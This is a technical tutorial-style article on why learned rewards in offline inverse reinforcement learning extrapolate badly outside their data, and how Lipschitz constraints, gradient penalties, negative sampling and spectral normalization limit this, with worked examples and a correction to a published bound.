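# Lipschitz constraints, gradient penalties and negative sampling for learned rewards outside their training data

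## Why a learned reward can be wrong where there is no data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by maximizing a numerical reward. At each time step the program observes a *state* (for a walking robot, the angles and speeds of its joints), takes an *action* (the torques of its motors) and receives a number, the reward for that step. Its *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, often with some randomness. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of future rewards in which each step counts a little less than the one before:

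$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. At the standard value of γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to a return of 100. An error of 0.1 in the reward of a single state becomes an error of 10 in the return if the policy stays in that state forever.

For many tasks, people can demonstrate good behaviour but can't write down a reward for it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of an expert's states and actions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) describes the usual form of the problem as a search for a cost function (a reward with its sign reversed) that is low for the expert and high for other policies. Comparing the expert with other policies normally means running those policies, which *offline* inverse reinforcement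 learning cannot do. *CLARE* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines the offline setting as one in which the algorithm has a fixed dataset, no reward labels and no contact with the environment. The dataset holds expert transitions and, in *CLARE*, lower-quality ones as well. Medicine and driving are obvious applications, since records are plentiful there and experiments are dangerous.

The learned reward is now usually a neural network, here called the reward network. One popular method trains a *discriminator*, a classifier that outputs the probability D that a state and action came from the expert rather than from some comparison data. Its output before conversion to a probability is the *logit*. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, discuss three ways of turning D into a reward. The formula −log(1 − D) is always positive, so it rewards every extra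 step, and a policy can collect more reward by circling near the expert's states without finishing the task. The formula log D is always negative, so it has the opposite bias, toward ending the episode early. The difference log D − log(1 − D) is the logit, and can take either sign. The choice also matters for inputs unlike any in the data, because log D can never rise above zero, while the other two rewards have no upper bound.

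The region of states and actions that the data covers is its *support*. Outside the support, the learned reward may fail to explain the task and may misguide the policy, a problem Yue and colleagues call *reward extrapolation error*. They attribute it to demonstrations that cover only part of the state space, combined with a network flexible enough to represent almost any function over the rest. The learned reward can be too high or too low there, but the usual complaint, which Park (2025) describes in *BiCQL-ML*, is that existing algorithms often overestimate the reward of unseen actions.

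### Two rewards that agree on every demonstration

For example, suppose a cart moves along a straight track and its position x is the only state. In every demonstration, the cart starts somewhere between 0 and 1, drives to a charging dock at x = 1 and stays there. The track continues past the dock, but the demonstrations contain no data beyond x = 1.

We can build two small reward networks from ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. The "climbing" network computes max(0, x), and the "peaked" network computes max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1).

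| Position x | Climbing network | Peaked network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 (the dock) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | −8 |
| 100 | 100 | −98 |

The two networks give the same output at every demonstrated position, so any loss computed only on the demonstrations is also the same. Past the dock, the gap between their outputs is 2(x − 1), which grows without limit, and raising the coefficient above 2 can make it grow arbitrarily fast. A policy that parks at the dock gets a return of about 100 under either network. Ignoring the drive there, a policy that parks at x = 10 gets about 1,000 under the climbing network and about −800 under the peaked one.

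Longer training does not help, because the unit max(0, x − 1) outputs zero on all the data. The loss therefore has zero gradient with respect to that unit's weights, and they keep their random initial values unless a separate penalty shrinks all weights. The full inverse reinforcement learning objective would distinguish the two networks, because the climbing one gives a higher reward to a cart that overshoots than to the expert. But checking this requires a cart that overshoots, or a trustworthy model of one, and a fixed set of demonstrations contains neither.

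This problem differs from *reward ambiguity*, the fact that many rewards make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's, so no amount of coverage rules it out. In the cart example, however, data from beyond the dock would solve the problem.

### What a network does past the edge of its data

Far enough out, the output of the cart's networks changes linearly along any ray from the origin, and the same is true of larger ReLU networks. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) explain why in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Each pattern of active and inactive units corresponds to a flat-sided region of the input space, and within that region the network is a single affine map, f(x) = Vx + a. There are finitely many regions and all of them are convex, so a ray can't re-enter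 a region it has left and must eventually stay in one. From that point on, the output rises or falls at a constant rate forever, or stays constant if the rate is exactly zero.

Hein and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, a ReLU classifier's confidence in some class tends to 100 percent as the input moves outward in almost every direction. For a discriminator, this means the logit tends to plus or minus infinity, so the network classifies states far from any recorded data as expert or non-expert behaviour with near-total confidence.

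The argument from regions does not show how far outside the data a network becomes linear. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, tested this by fitting straight lines to the predictions of trained ReLU networks outside their training range. Every fit had an R² above 0.99, which means the networks become linear almost as soon as the data stops. For two-layer networks in an idealized regime (infinite width, infinitesimal training steps), they also proved that the slope approaches its limit at a rate of 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin.

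Straight-line extrapolation is sometimes correct. Xu and colleagues showed that a ReLU network recovers a linear target everywhere, given enough data and a training distribution that extends in all directions. The errors became much larger when they held one input dimension constant in training or restricted some dimensions to one sign. Expert demonstrations tend to be limited in similar ways. A good walker is always upright and moving forward, so a reward network trained on its demonstrations gets data with almost no variation in tilt and no backward motion.

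The limiting slope depends on the training data and often continues the trend at the edge of that data. This does not help in the cart example, because the reward rises all the way to the dock and the climbing network naturally continues that trend.

The theorem of Hein and colleagues needs an unbounded input space, and they note that it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values have limits. Joint angles have limits too, so a wrong slope acts over a finite distance, though a steep slope can cause a large error even over a short one. The activation function also matters. Smooth activations do not always prevent divergence. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, measured a GELU network and found that it diverged on both sides, even though a single GELU unit (a smooth relative of ReLU) flattens out on one. Tanh units level off, and the discriminator of Kostrikov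 and colleagues used them. A network whose last hidden layer consists of tanh units has bounded output, so its errors are bounded, but the level at which it settles can still be too high.

However, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the data, and that this constant approximates the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. How reassuring this is for a learned reward depends on the constant. For a discriminator trained on equal amounts of expert and other data, it is D = 0.5, a logit of zero. Unseen states would then score below expert behaviour but above known bad behaviour, so a weak policy can still increase its reward by moving to them. The finding also describes only what often happens as inputs move away from the data, whereas a policy trained to maximize the reward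 favours inputs that score highly, which may be the exceptions.

### Why optimization finds the overestimates

Xu and Denil (2019) illustrate the problem in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* with a one-dimensional example. The reward model fits its annotated states well but vastly overestimates the true reward over a wide stretch with no annotations. They observe that policy learning tends to exploit such errors.

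Optimizing a policy against a learned reward tends to select states whose reward the network overestimates. Suppose that 1,000 unvisited states are equally good, and that the network's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A random state has an expected error of 0, but the state with the highest predicted reward has an expected error of about 3.2. With a million states, it is about 4.9. Real errors are not independent, so these numbers are only indicative, but a harder search generally finds a state with a larger overestimate. A low average error on held-out data is therefore weak evidence that the error will be low in the states where the policy ends up.

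Underestimated rewards do not offset overestimated ones, because the policy responds to them differently. It avoids states that the network scores too low, so it may miss a good opportunity. It seeks out states that the network scores too high, and collects the error again at every step it stays there. *SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in the offline setting, an overestimated reward inflates the value network's predicted returns, which then pull the policy away from the demonstrations. Similarly, *RENEW* (2026) describes how a policy that plans in a learned model of the environment's dynamics will find and exploit the model's unreliable transitions.

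When a policy scores highly on the learned reward in this way while its true return stagnates or falls, the result is *reward exploitation*.

### Retrained rewards and frozen rewards

Online adversarial imitation, the family of methods that Ho and Ermon started, updates the reward in rounds. Each round runs the current policy in the environment, trains the discriminator to separate the policy's data from the expert's, and improves the policy against the new reward. If the climbing network is the starting reward, the cart's policy drives to x = 10. The next round of discriminator training includes x = 10 with the label "not expert", which lowers the reward there and removes the incentive to overshoot. An exploited state thus soon becomes a *negative sample*, an input on which training pushes the reward down. Kostrikov and colleagues draw the policy's data from a replay buffer of past experience,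 so states that an early policy exploited can remain negative samples in later rounds.

The correction creates its own problem because it counts everything the policy does as negative, including what it does well. Xu and Denil point out that once the policy begins to succeed, the discriminator can separate the two sources only by using irrelevant features, and the reward ends up low regardless of the state.

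The reward left at the end of adversarial training also cannot be safely reused. *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) notes that adversarially learned rewards tend to explain behaviour only locally, for the current policy, because the reward can lose the signal it gave to an earlier one. For later use, the paper took a reward model from an earlier training iteration instead of the final one. In the ideal end state of adversarial training, the discriminator cannot tell expert from policy at all, which makes it nearly useless as a reward for training a new policy.

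A *frozen reward* receives no further updates while the policy trains against it. In offline training, the policy's visit to x = 10 is only computed. No cart goes there, so no observation can correct the network's prediction. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that value estimates have the same problem, because without interaction there are no new state-action pairs to correct their errors. A frozen reward therefore has to be accurate in advance for states the policy has not yet visited. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) sets this requirement for reward models in general, so that they steer the policy towards good unvisited states as well as away from bad ones.

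In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games with a reward model learned from comparisons between short clips of play, and updated the model as the agent learned. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed. Similar dips occurred when the model was updated during training, but they were temporary. Agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen. The updates relied on fresh preference labels rather than a discriminator, so the parallel with adversarial imitation is close but not exact.

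Freezing a learned reward does not always lead to failure, though. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, fitted reward models to early data from seven simulated tasks, froze them and continued training the policy. In five tasks, the result matched an agent trained on the true reward. In a gridworld called Absent Supervisor, nine of ten runs scored below that agent's worst run. On the simulated Ant robot, average performance looked fine, but in one run the policy exploited errors in the frozen model, driving the predicted return far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed. The setting was also easier than offline inverse reinforcement learning, because the models were fitted to observed numerical rewards and the robot data came from random behaviour rather than an expert's narrow range of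 behaviour.

### Three assumptions about unvisited states

If nothing will correct the reward later, its designer has to decide in advance how it should behave outside the training data. Ho and Ermon's analysis includes the extreme case, where the cost function is unrestricted and exactly matching a finite set of demonstrations forces the policy to avoid every state-action pair missing from them. Any milder treatment requires an assumption about unvisited states, and the three methods that follow rely on different ones.

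*Spectral normalization* divides each weight matrix of the network by its largest singular value, which bounds the network's Lipschitz constant (the largest ratio of change in output to change in input). This method assumes that the true reward changes slowly everywhere. A *gradient penalty* adds a loss term that pushes the norm of the network's gradient with respect to its input towards or below a target at sampled points. It assumes that the reward changes slowly near those points. *Negative sampling* trains the network to give low values to chosen inputs outside the demonstrations, and it assumes that those inputs are bad. If one of them is good behaviour, it is a *false negative*, and the policy learns to avoid something it should do.

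## What a bound on slope implies about unvisited states

A function f is *Lipschitz continuous* if some constant k limits how fast its output can change:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le k\, d(x, x') \quad \text{for every pair of inputs } x, x'$$

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between the two inputs, and the smallest k that works is the function's *Lipschitz constant*. For a differentiable function on a convex region, this constant equals the largest gradient norm, so a Lipschitz constraint is an upper limit on slope.

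In the cart example, the climbing network has slope 1 at every positive position, while the peaked network has slope 1 up to the dock and −1 past it. Both have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Fitting the demonstrations requires a slope of 1, so any slope limit that allows this fit also allows both networks. A limit of 1 excludes steeper variants, such as max(0, x) + 1000·max(0, x − 1), which matches the same demonstrations but outputs 9,010 at x = 10.

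The definition covers every pair of inputs, but much of the imitation literature uses a *local* version. In *Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness*, Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) require the inequality to hold around each point for all inputs closer than a radius r. If this local property holds around every point of a convex space, it implies the global one, because a straight path between any two inputs can be divided into steps shorter than r, and the changes along those steps add up to at most k times the whole distance.

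The difference appears when the inequality holds only around some points. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, penalize the gradient at sampled inputs and describe the result as Lipschitz continuity near those samples. If all the samples lie between 0 and 1, the variant that outputs 9,010 satisfies the constraint, because its slope there is 1. The limits derived below assume the inequality holds everywhere, so they fail for any state connected to the data only through a region where the slope is unconstrained.

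The bound also has to apply to the reward itself. Blondé and colleagues point out that a bound of k on the slope of a discriminator's probability D does not bound the slope of the reward −log(1 − D), which can be as large as k/(1 − D), or 100k at D = 0.99. A bound of k on the slope of the logit does limit the reward's slope to k, because neither −log(1 − D) nor log D changes faster than the logit.

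### The highest and lowest rewards that fit

Suppose a reward network outputs r_i at data point x_i and has a Lipschitz constant of at most k. At a new state x, a distance d_i from that point, its output must lie between r_i − k·d_i and r_i + k·d_i. Every data point imposes such a range, and the output has to satisfy all of them:

$$\max_i\,(r_i - k\,d_i) \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; \min_i\,(r_i + k\,d_i)$$

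The two sides are the lower and upper *McShane–Whitney envelopes*, which date from McShane's *Extension of range of functions* (1934) and work that Whitney published the same year. The slope bound alone gives no tighter limits, because each envelope fits the data and obeys the bound. The upper envelope obeys the bound because it is the minimum of the cones r_i + k·d_i, each with slope k, and taking a minimum never makes a function steeper. It fits the data because the cone centred at a data point x_j equals r_j there, and another cone could be lower only if the values at two data points differed by more than k times the distance between them, which the bound excludes.

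Sanjuan, Sánchez Pérez and Arnau (2026), in *Robust Pair–Restricted Lipschitz Regression with Global–Local Transfer*, note that the gap between the envelopes is at most 2k times the distance to the nearest data point. Uncertainty about the reward therefore grows at most linearly as a policy moves away from the data.

In one dimension, let r(2) = 1 and r(4) = 0, with k = 0.5. The table shows the range that each known value allows at x = 10 and the effect of adding a negative sample, r(8) = 0.

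| Known value | Distance to x = 10 | Lowest reward allowed | Highest reward allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(2) = 1 | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| r(4) = 0 | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| r(8) = 0 (negative sample) | 2 | −1 | 1 |

With the first two values alone, the reward at x = 10 can be anything from −3 to 3. At γ = 0.99, a policy that stays there could have a return of up to 300, compared with 100 at the best recorded state. The negative sample lowers the upper limit on the reward to 1, which limits the return from staying there to 100.

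Smoothness alone thus limits how much a learned reward can overestimate unvisited states, but it doesn't make their rewards low. In the cart example with k = 1, the climbing network follows the upper envelope past the dock and the peaked network follows the lower one. The constraint allows both networks, and any value between them at each state past the dock.

*A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) uses the midpoint of the two envelopes, which has the smallest worst-case error. It also shows how to build the midpoint exactly as a ReLU network when distance is the sum of the coordinate differences. For the cart, the midpoint is a constant reward of 1 past the dock, so the policy would have no incentive either to overshoot or to stop.

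*Dreaming machine learning* (Calabuig, Falciani and Sánchez-Pérez, 2019) instead uses the pessimistic choice, the lower envelope, to extend a reward function for trading strategies. The lower envelope never exceeds the highest reward in the data, so a policy that maximizes it has no unvisited state to exploit. However, it also underrates good states, by an amount that grows with their distance from the data. Ordinary training with a slope constraint does not select this envelope, because it only requires the network to fit the data and stay between the lower and upper envelopes. ReLU networks tend to continue the trend at the edge of the data, which can take them to the upper envelope.

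### Where the numbers come from

In inverse reinforcement learning, the values r_i are the network's own outputs on the demonstrations, not observed rewards. The envelopes therefore limit the network's outputs at other states, whether or not the r_i are correct. Bounding the network's error requires an assumption about the true reward. If the network matches the true reward at the data, and the true reward has Lipschitz constant k*, then the error at distance d from the data is at most (k + k*)·d.

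The assumption that the true reward has a bounded slope fails when the reward jumps. A reward that is 1 inside a goal region and 0 outside it has no finite Lipschitz constant at the boundary. The output of a network with a Lipschitz constant of k = 0.5 needs a distance of at least 2 to fall from 1 to 0, so if the network is correct inside the region, it overestimates the reward in a band of states just outside. The same problem may arise when a walking robot goes from leaning to falling.

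The data gives only a minimum for k. As a practical default, Hong and colleagues suggest the largest ratio of change in output to distance between any two training points, which is 0.5 in the example. But the true reward could be steeper where there is no data. Noise can also make the estimate far too large, since two almost identical states with slightly different labels produce a huge ratio. Sanjuan and colleagues handle noise by choosing fitted values that balance closeness to the labels against the slope needed to connect the fitted values. Each fitting error then widens the range around its data point by the size of the error.

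### What negative samples add, and how many it takes

A negative sample sets a low reward at one point, and a slope bound of k limits how fast the reward can rise around it. A sample with value n therefore keeps the reward at or below R within a distance of (R − n)/k. In the example, a value of 0 keeps the reward at or below 1 for a distance of 2 on either side of x = 8. Without the slope bound, the sample would not limit the reward at any other state, because the network could output 0 at x = 8 and 1,000 at x = 8.01.

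The slope bound also limits how close negatives can be to expert states. If the bound is k, a negative with target reward n must be at least (r − n)/k away from an expert state with reward r, or no network within the bound can fit both. In the example, fitting both a negative of −1 at x = 3 and the expert's reward at x = 2 would require a slope of 2. Training would have to either lower the expert's reward or leave the negative's reward too high.

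For the cart with k = 1, a negative with value 0 at x = 2 forces the reward to start falling at the dock, which excludes the climbing network. Past x = 2, the reward can climb again, reaching as much as 1 at x = 3 and 8 at x = 10. Keeping it at or below 1 along the whole track requires more negatives at x = 4, x = 6, and so on.

Every state that the policy might reach has to lie within the radius of some negative. On a line, this takes few negatives, but the number required grows exponentially with dimension. This number is a *covering number*, which Hong and colleagues define as the smallest number of points such that every state is within a given distance of one of them.

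The simulated HalfCheetah robot has a state with 17 coordinates. If each is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a grid of negatives with a spacing of 0.5 needs 2^17 = 131,072 points, one for each cell formed by dividing every axis in half. A spacing of 0.25 needs 4^17 points, or about 17 billion. Adding the robot's six action coordinates to the 0.5 grid raises its count to 8.4 million.

Even the first grid leaves some states far from every negative. A corner of a cell differs from the nearest negative by 0.25 in each of the 17 coordinates, so the Euclidean distance between them is 0.25·√17, or about 1.03, which is longer than the side of the cube. Comparing volumes shows that placing every state within a Euclidean distance of 0.25 of a negative would take more than 100 billion negatives.

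The same limit would apply to accurate data about the true reward. Hong and colleagues show that, with N well-placed exact values, the midpoint of the envelopes has a worst-case error of order N^(−1/d) in d dimensions. Halving that error takes 2^d times as many points.

These counts assume that the policy can reach the entire cube. A robot's joints constrain one another, so its reachable states may form a set of much lower dimension. The sampling guarantees of Hong and colleagues depend on the dimension of the set the data fills. In practice, a negative-sampling method has to concentrate on states a policy is likely to reach, and its success depends on how well it picks them.

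### Units and distances change the constraint

A Lipschitz constant is in units of reward per unit of distance. If we measure the cart's position in centimetres instead of metres and keep k at 1, the reward can change by up to 100 over each metre of track, instead of 1.

With several inputs, the units also determine which directions the bound restricts most. Suppose a joint angle ranges from −1 to 1 radian and a joint speed from −10 to 10 radians per second. With a slope bound of k = 0.5, the reward can change by at most 1 across the full range of angles but by as much as 10 across the full range of speeds.

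A common remedy is to divide each input by its standard deviation in the data, but this can weaken the bound when the data are expert demonstrations. If a walker's tilt has a standard deviation of 0.01 radians in the demonstrations, a tilt of 0.5 radians becomes a distance of 50 from upright. At k = 0.5, the reward at that tilt can be up to 25 higher than at upright. The bound is therefore loosest in the directions in which the expert varied least, where the network also has the least data. Scaling each input by its physical range avoids this problem.

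Sanjuan and colleagues learn the scaling. They give each coordinate a weight in the distance and choose the weights that minimize prediction error. If a coordinate's weight is zero, the function cannot depend on it. But prediction error on a fixed set of demonstrations can't be used to choose the weight of a coordinate that never varied in them.

The distance doesn't have to be Euclidean. Calabuig and colleagues add the angle between two vectors of trades to a multiple of their Euclidean distance. Two investments in opposite directions are then at least 1 apart, however small they are, so the reward can treat them differently. The envelopes work for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality (going from a to c via b is never shorter than going directly), but Calabuig and colleagues warn that they can fail without it.

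Switching between distances also loosens the bound. When Hong and colleagues approximate a function with a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of L, their ReLU construction guarantees only that the approximation's Euclidean constant is at most L·√d, or about 4.1L in 17 dimensions. A value of k is therefore hard to interpret, or to compare between papers, without knowing the input scaling and the distance used.

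### From the reward to long-run value

The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. A bound on the slope of Q limits how much the predicted return can rise as the policy departs from the data. It also limits how much return is lost through imperfect imitation. In *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022) proved that an imitator's return falls short of the expert's by at most the slope bound on the imitator's Q, times the average distance between their actions, divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor.

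Rachelson and Lagoudakis (2010), in *On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making*, proved the standard result about this slope. Let the reward, the dynamics and the policy have Lipschitz constants L_r, L_p and L_π, and let the distance between two state-action pairs be the distance between the states plus the distance between the actions. Now shift the current pair by a small amount ε. The next state shifts by at most L_p·ε, and the policy's response to it shifts by at most L_π·L_p·ε, so the next pair shifts by at most L_p(1 + L_π)·ε. Every later step multiplies the shift by the same factor and the discount by γ, while each reward changes by at most L_r times the current shift. Adding up the series gives

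$$L_Q = \frac{L_r}{1 - \gamma L_p (1 + L_\pi)}, \quad \text{provided that } \gamma L_p (1 + L_\pi) < 1$$

The result extends to random dynamics if the shift between two distributions of next states is measured by their Kantorovich distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Maran and colleagues show that this bound can't be improved in general. In their example, the state s lies between −1 and 1, there is one action, the reward is s, and the next state is 1.15s, clipped to the allowed range. With γ = 0.75, the slope of the value function at s = 0 is 1/(1 − 0.8625) = 7.27, which equals the bound. With γ = 0.9, the product γL_p is 1.035 and the slope at zero is infinite, even though the reward has a slope of 1.

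### An error in a published bound

Blondé and colleagues give a different formula for a learned reward with Lipschitz constant δ, in a deterministic environment with a deterministic policy. Let A bound the slope of the dynamics with respect to the state and action together, and let B bound the slope of the policy. With C = A²·max(1, B²), their result for an infinite horizon is

$$\text{slope of } Q \le \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1 - \gamma^2 C}}, \quad \text{provided that } \gamma^2 C < 1$$

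The proof contains an error. The gradient of Q is a discounted sum of the gradients of future rewards, and the proof cites the triangle inequality to bound the squared norm of this sum by the sum of the squared norms. The triangle inequality only bounds the norm of a sum by the sum of the norms. For two copies of the same vector v, the squared norm of the sum is 4‖v‖², while the sum of the squared norms is 2‖v‖².

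A simple counterexample shows that the formula itself is false. Let the reward be s and the next state 0.8s regardless of the action, with γ = 0.9. The value is then s·(1 + 0.72 + 0.72² + …), which has a slope of 1/(1 − 0.72) = 3.57. Here δ = 1, A = 0.8 and B = 0, so the formula gives a bound of 1.44. The example of Maran and colleagues also contradicts it, because the slope there is 7.27 and the formula's bound is 1.98.

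The discrepancy grows as γA approaches 1. If the state never changes, as with a parked cart, then A = 1. At γ = 0.99, the value's slope is then 100 times the reward's, but the formula gives 7.1 times.

A correct bound follows from the shifting argument of Rachelson and Lagoudakis, with Euclidean distance in place of their sum. If the current state-action pair shifts by ε, the next state shifts by at most Aε and the next action by at most BAε. By Pythagoras, the next pair shifts by at most A√(1 + B²)·ε. Repeating this step and adding up the discounted changes in reward gives

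$$\text{slope of } Q \le \frac{\delta}{1 - \gamma A \sqrt{1 + B^2}}, \quad \text{provided that } \gamma A \sqrt{1 + B^2} < 1$$

For the counterexample, this equals the true slope of 3.57.

The published per-step factor is also wrong, because the published proof has the same mistake where it combines the effects of the next state and the next action. It uses A·max(1, B) instead of A√(1 + B²), which makes its condition for a finite slope wrong too. For example, let the next state be 0.6(s + a), clipped to between −1 and 1, with the policy a = s, the reward s and γ = 0.9. Each step multiplies a small s by 1.2, so the discounted contributions to the slope grow by a factor of 1.08 per step and the value has infinite slope at zero. The published formula gives a bound of 1.55 on that slope. The corrected factor, γA√(1 + B²), is 1.08, which is greater than 1 and so gives no finite bound.

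The qualitative argument of Blondé and colleagues still holds after the correction. As long as the condition is met, a smoother reward gives a proportionally smoother value, and steep dynamics or a steep policy still cause what they call *compounding variations*. Memarian and colleagues derived a bound for the optimal policy under a different condition on the dynamics. They add up the slopes rather than their squares, so their result does not share the error.

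The error matters to anyone who uses the constant as a guarantee. Rachelson and Lagoudakis, for instance, compute how far from a state its best action remains the best. If the action beats every alternative by a margin Δ in that state, it stays best within a radius of Δ/(2L_Q). For a margin of 1, a slope of 3.57 gives a radius of 0.14. The erroneous slope of 1.44 would give 0.35, which includes states where the action has not been proven best.

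### When the value bound becomes infinite

The corrected bound becomes infinite once γA√(1 + B²) reaches 1. At γ = 0.99, this happens at A = 1.01 for a policy that ignores the state, and at A = 0.71 for a policy with slope 1. Over a finite number of steps, the sum of shifts stays finite but may be too large to be useful. For example, a per-step factor of 1.05 over 1,000 steps allows a value slope of more than 10^22 times the reward slope.

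Maran and colleagues call the corresponding condition in the standard theorem very demanding. It requires a discount factor far below 1 or dynamics that pull all states together when the action is the same. A policy that hardly reacts to the state can help satisfy the condition but is not enough alone. Gottesman, Asadi and colleagues (2021) likewise found that Q is not Lipschitz continuous in many typical domains.

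The bound can be infinite even when the slope is finite, because it doesn't account for a policy that counteracts the dynamics. Suppose the next state is 1.2s + a and the policy is a = −0.7s. The dynamics alone push the state away from zero, but under the policy the next state is 0.5s. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of s, the value has a slope of 1/(1 − 0.45) = 1.82. The corrected bound has a per-step factor of 1.72, so it gives no finite limit, and neither does the theorem of Rachelson and Lagoudakis.

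*On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (Harder and Peitz, 2024) avoids this problem by treating the policy and the environment as one system. If this system has a Lipschitz constant L below 1/γ, the value is Lipschitz continuous. If L is larger and the state space is bounded, the value is still *Hölder continuous*, which is a weaker property. The difference between two states' values is then at most a constant times the distance between the states raised to the power ln(1/γ)/ln L. For γ = 0.99 and L = 1.1, this power is about 0.105, so bringing two states 1,000 times closer together only halves the bound on the difference between their values.

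They also cite an extreme case in which the state x lies between 0 and 1, the reward is x, and the next state is 4x(1 − x). Although the reward has a slope of 1 everywhere, the value has no derivative anywhere for any γ of at least 0.5. Adding a little Gaussian noise to the state at every step makes the value differentiable, though it may still be steep.

All these results concern the exact Q-function for the learned reward. An offline algorithm uses a *critic*, a second network that estimates Q from the dataset, and Blondé and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem applies to the critic only to the extent that this estimate is accurate. The critic has its own weights and extrapolates in its own way, so constraining the slope of the reward network does not directly limit the critic's output at unseen actions.

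## Spectral normalization step by step

Ordinary training puts no limit on a network's slope, and measuring the slope afterwards is hard. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network. Spectral normalization instead constrains the weights so that an easily computed upper bound on the constant always holds. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues introduced it in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) to stabilize image generators, which train against a discriminator much as an imitation policy does.

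The *spectral norm* of a weight matrix W, written σ(W), is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. If two inputs to a layer are a distance d apart, multiplying them by W leaves them at most σ(W)·d apart. The layer's bias shifts both by the same amount, and a ReLU, whose slope is 0 or 1, can't move them further apart. Each layer therefore multiplies the distance by at most its spectral norm, and a network f with L layers satisfies

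$$\text{Lipschitz constant of } f \;\le\; \sigma(W_1)\,\sigma(W_2)\cdots\sigma(W_L)$$

The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives the same product for any network of linear or convolutional layers whose activations have slopes of at most 1. Dividing every matrix by its spectral norm makes each factor 1, so the network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

### Estimating the norm and dividing by it

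An exact singular value decomposition at every training update would be slow, so Miyato and colleagues use *power iteration*. This method multiplies a vector alternately by Wᵀ and W, rescaling it to length 1 each time. Every multiplication stretches the vector most along the leading singular direction, which soon dominates. Each update has three steps for every layer:

1. Take the vector u stored from the previous update (at the start, a random vector). Compute v = Wᵀu/‖Wᵀu‖, then replace u with Wv/‖Wv‖.
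2. Estimate σ(W) as uᵀWv, and use W/σ(W) in place of W when computing the network's output.
3. Differentiate the loss with respect to the original W, including the effect of the division, and update W.

"Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks" reports that one round of power iteration per update was enough in its experiments, because W changes little between updates and the stored u is already close to W's top left singular vector.

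For example, the matrix

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

has singular values 3 and 1. Starting from u = (1, 0), the first round gives an estimate of 2.864 and the second gives 2.998.

The estimate never exceeds the true norm, because u and v have length 1 and W stretches no unit vector by more than σ(W). Any error makes the divisor too small and leaves the layer's norm slightly above 1. After one round in the example, the normalized matrix has a norm of 1.048. Miyato and colleagues measured the norms of seven convolutional layers during training and found them mostly between 1 and 1.05, though two layers were off by more than 0.1 at the beginning. Seven layers with norms of 1.05 would raise the bound to 1.41. For a frozen reward, this is easy to fix with one exact decomposition per layer before freezing, which takes little compute.

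### How loose the product is

Now add a second layer, W₂ = (1, −1), with ReLU units in between and no biases. The network computes

$$f(x) = \max(0,\, 2x_1 + x_2) - \max(0,\, x_1 + 2x_2)$$

The spectral norm of W₂ is √2, so the product bound is 3√2, or 4.24. The true slope depends on which hidden units are active:

| Active hidden units | Gradient of f | Slope | Slope after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
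| Both | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 0.33 |
| First only | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 0.53 |
| Second only | (−1, −2) | 2.24 | 0.53 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The network's true Lipschitz constant is 2.24, a little over half the bound of 4.24. Normalization divides every slope by that bound, which lowers the constant to 0.53, below the limit of 1.

The product is too large because it treats the direction each layer stretches most as the one the next layer also stretches most. Here W₁ stretches the direction (1, 1) threefold, but W₂ takes the difference of the two hidden units, which cancels that direction when both are active. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds that the product ignores the limits on activation slopes, which lie between 0 and 1 for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. In this example, checking the slopes 0 and 1 for each unit gives the exact answer. *Computable Lipschitz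 Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) found the product the loosest of the bounds it compared.

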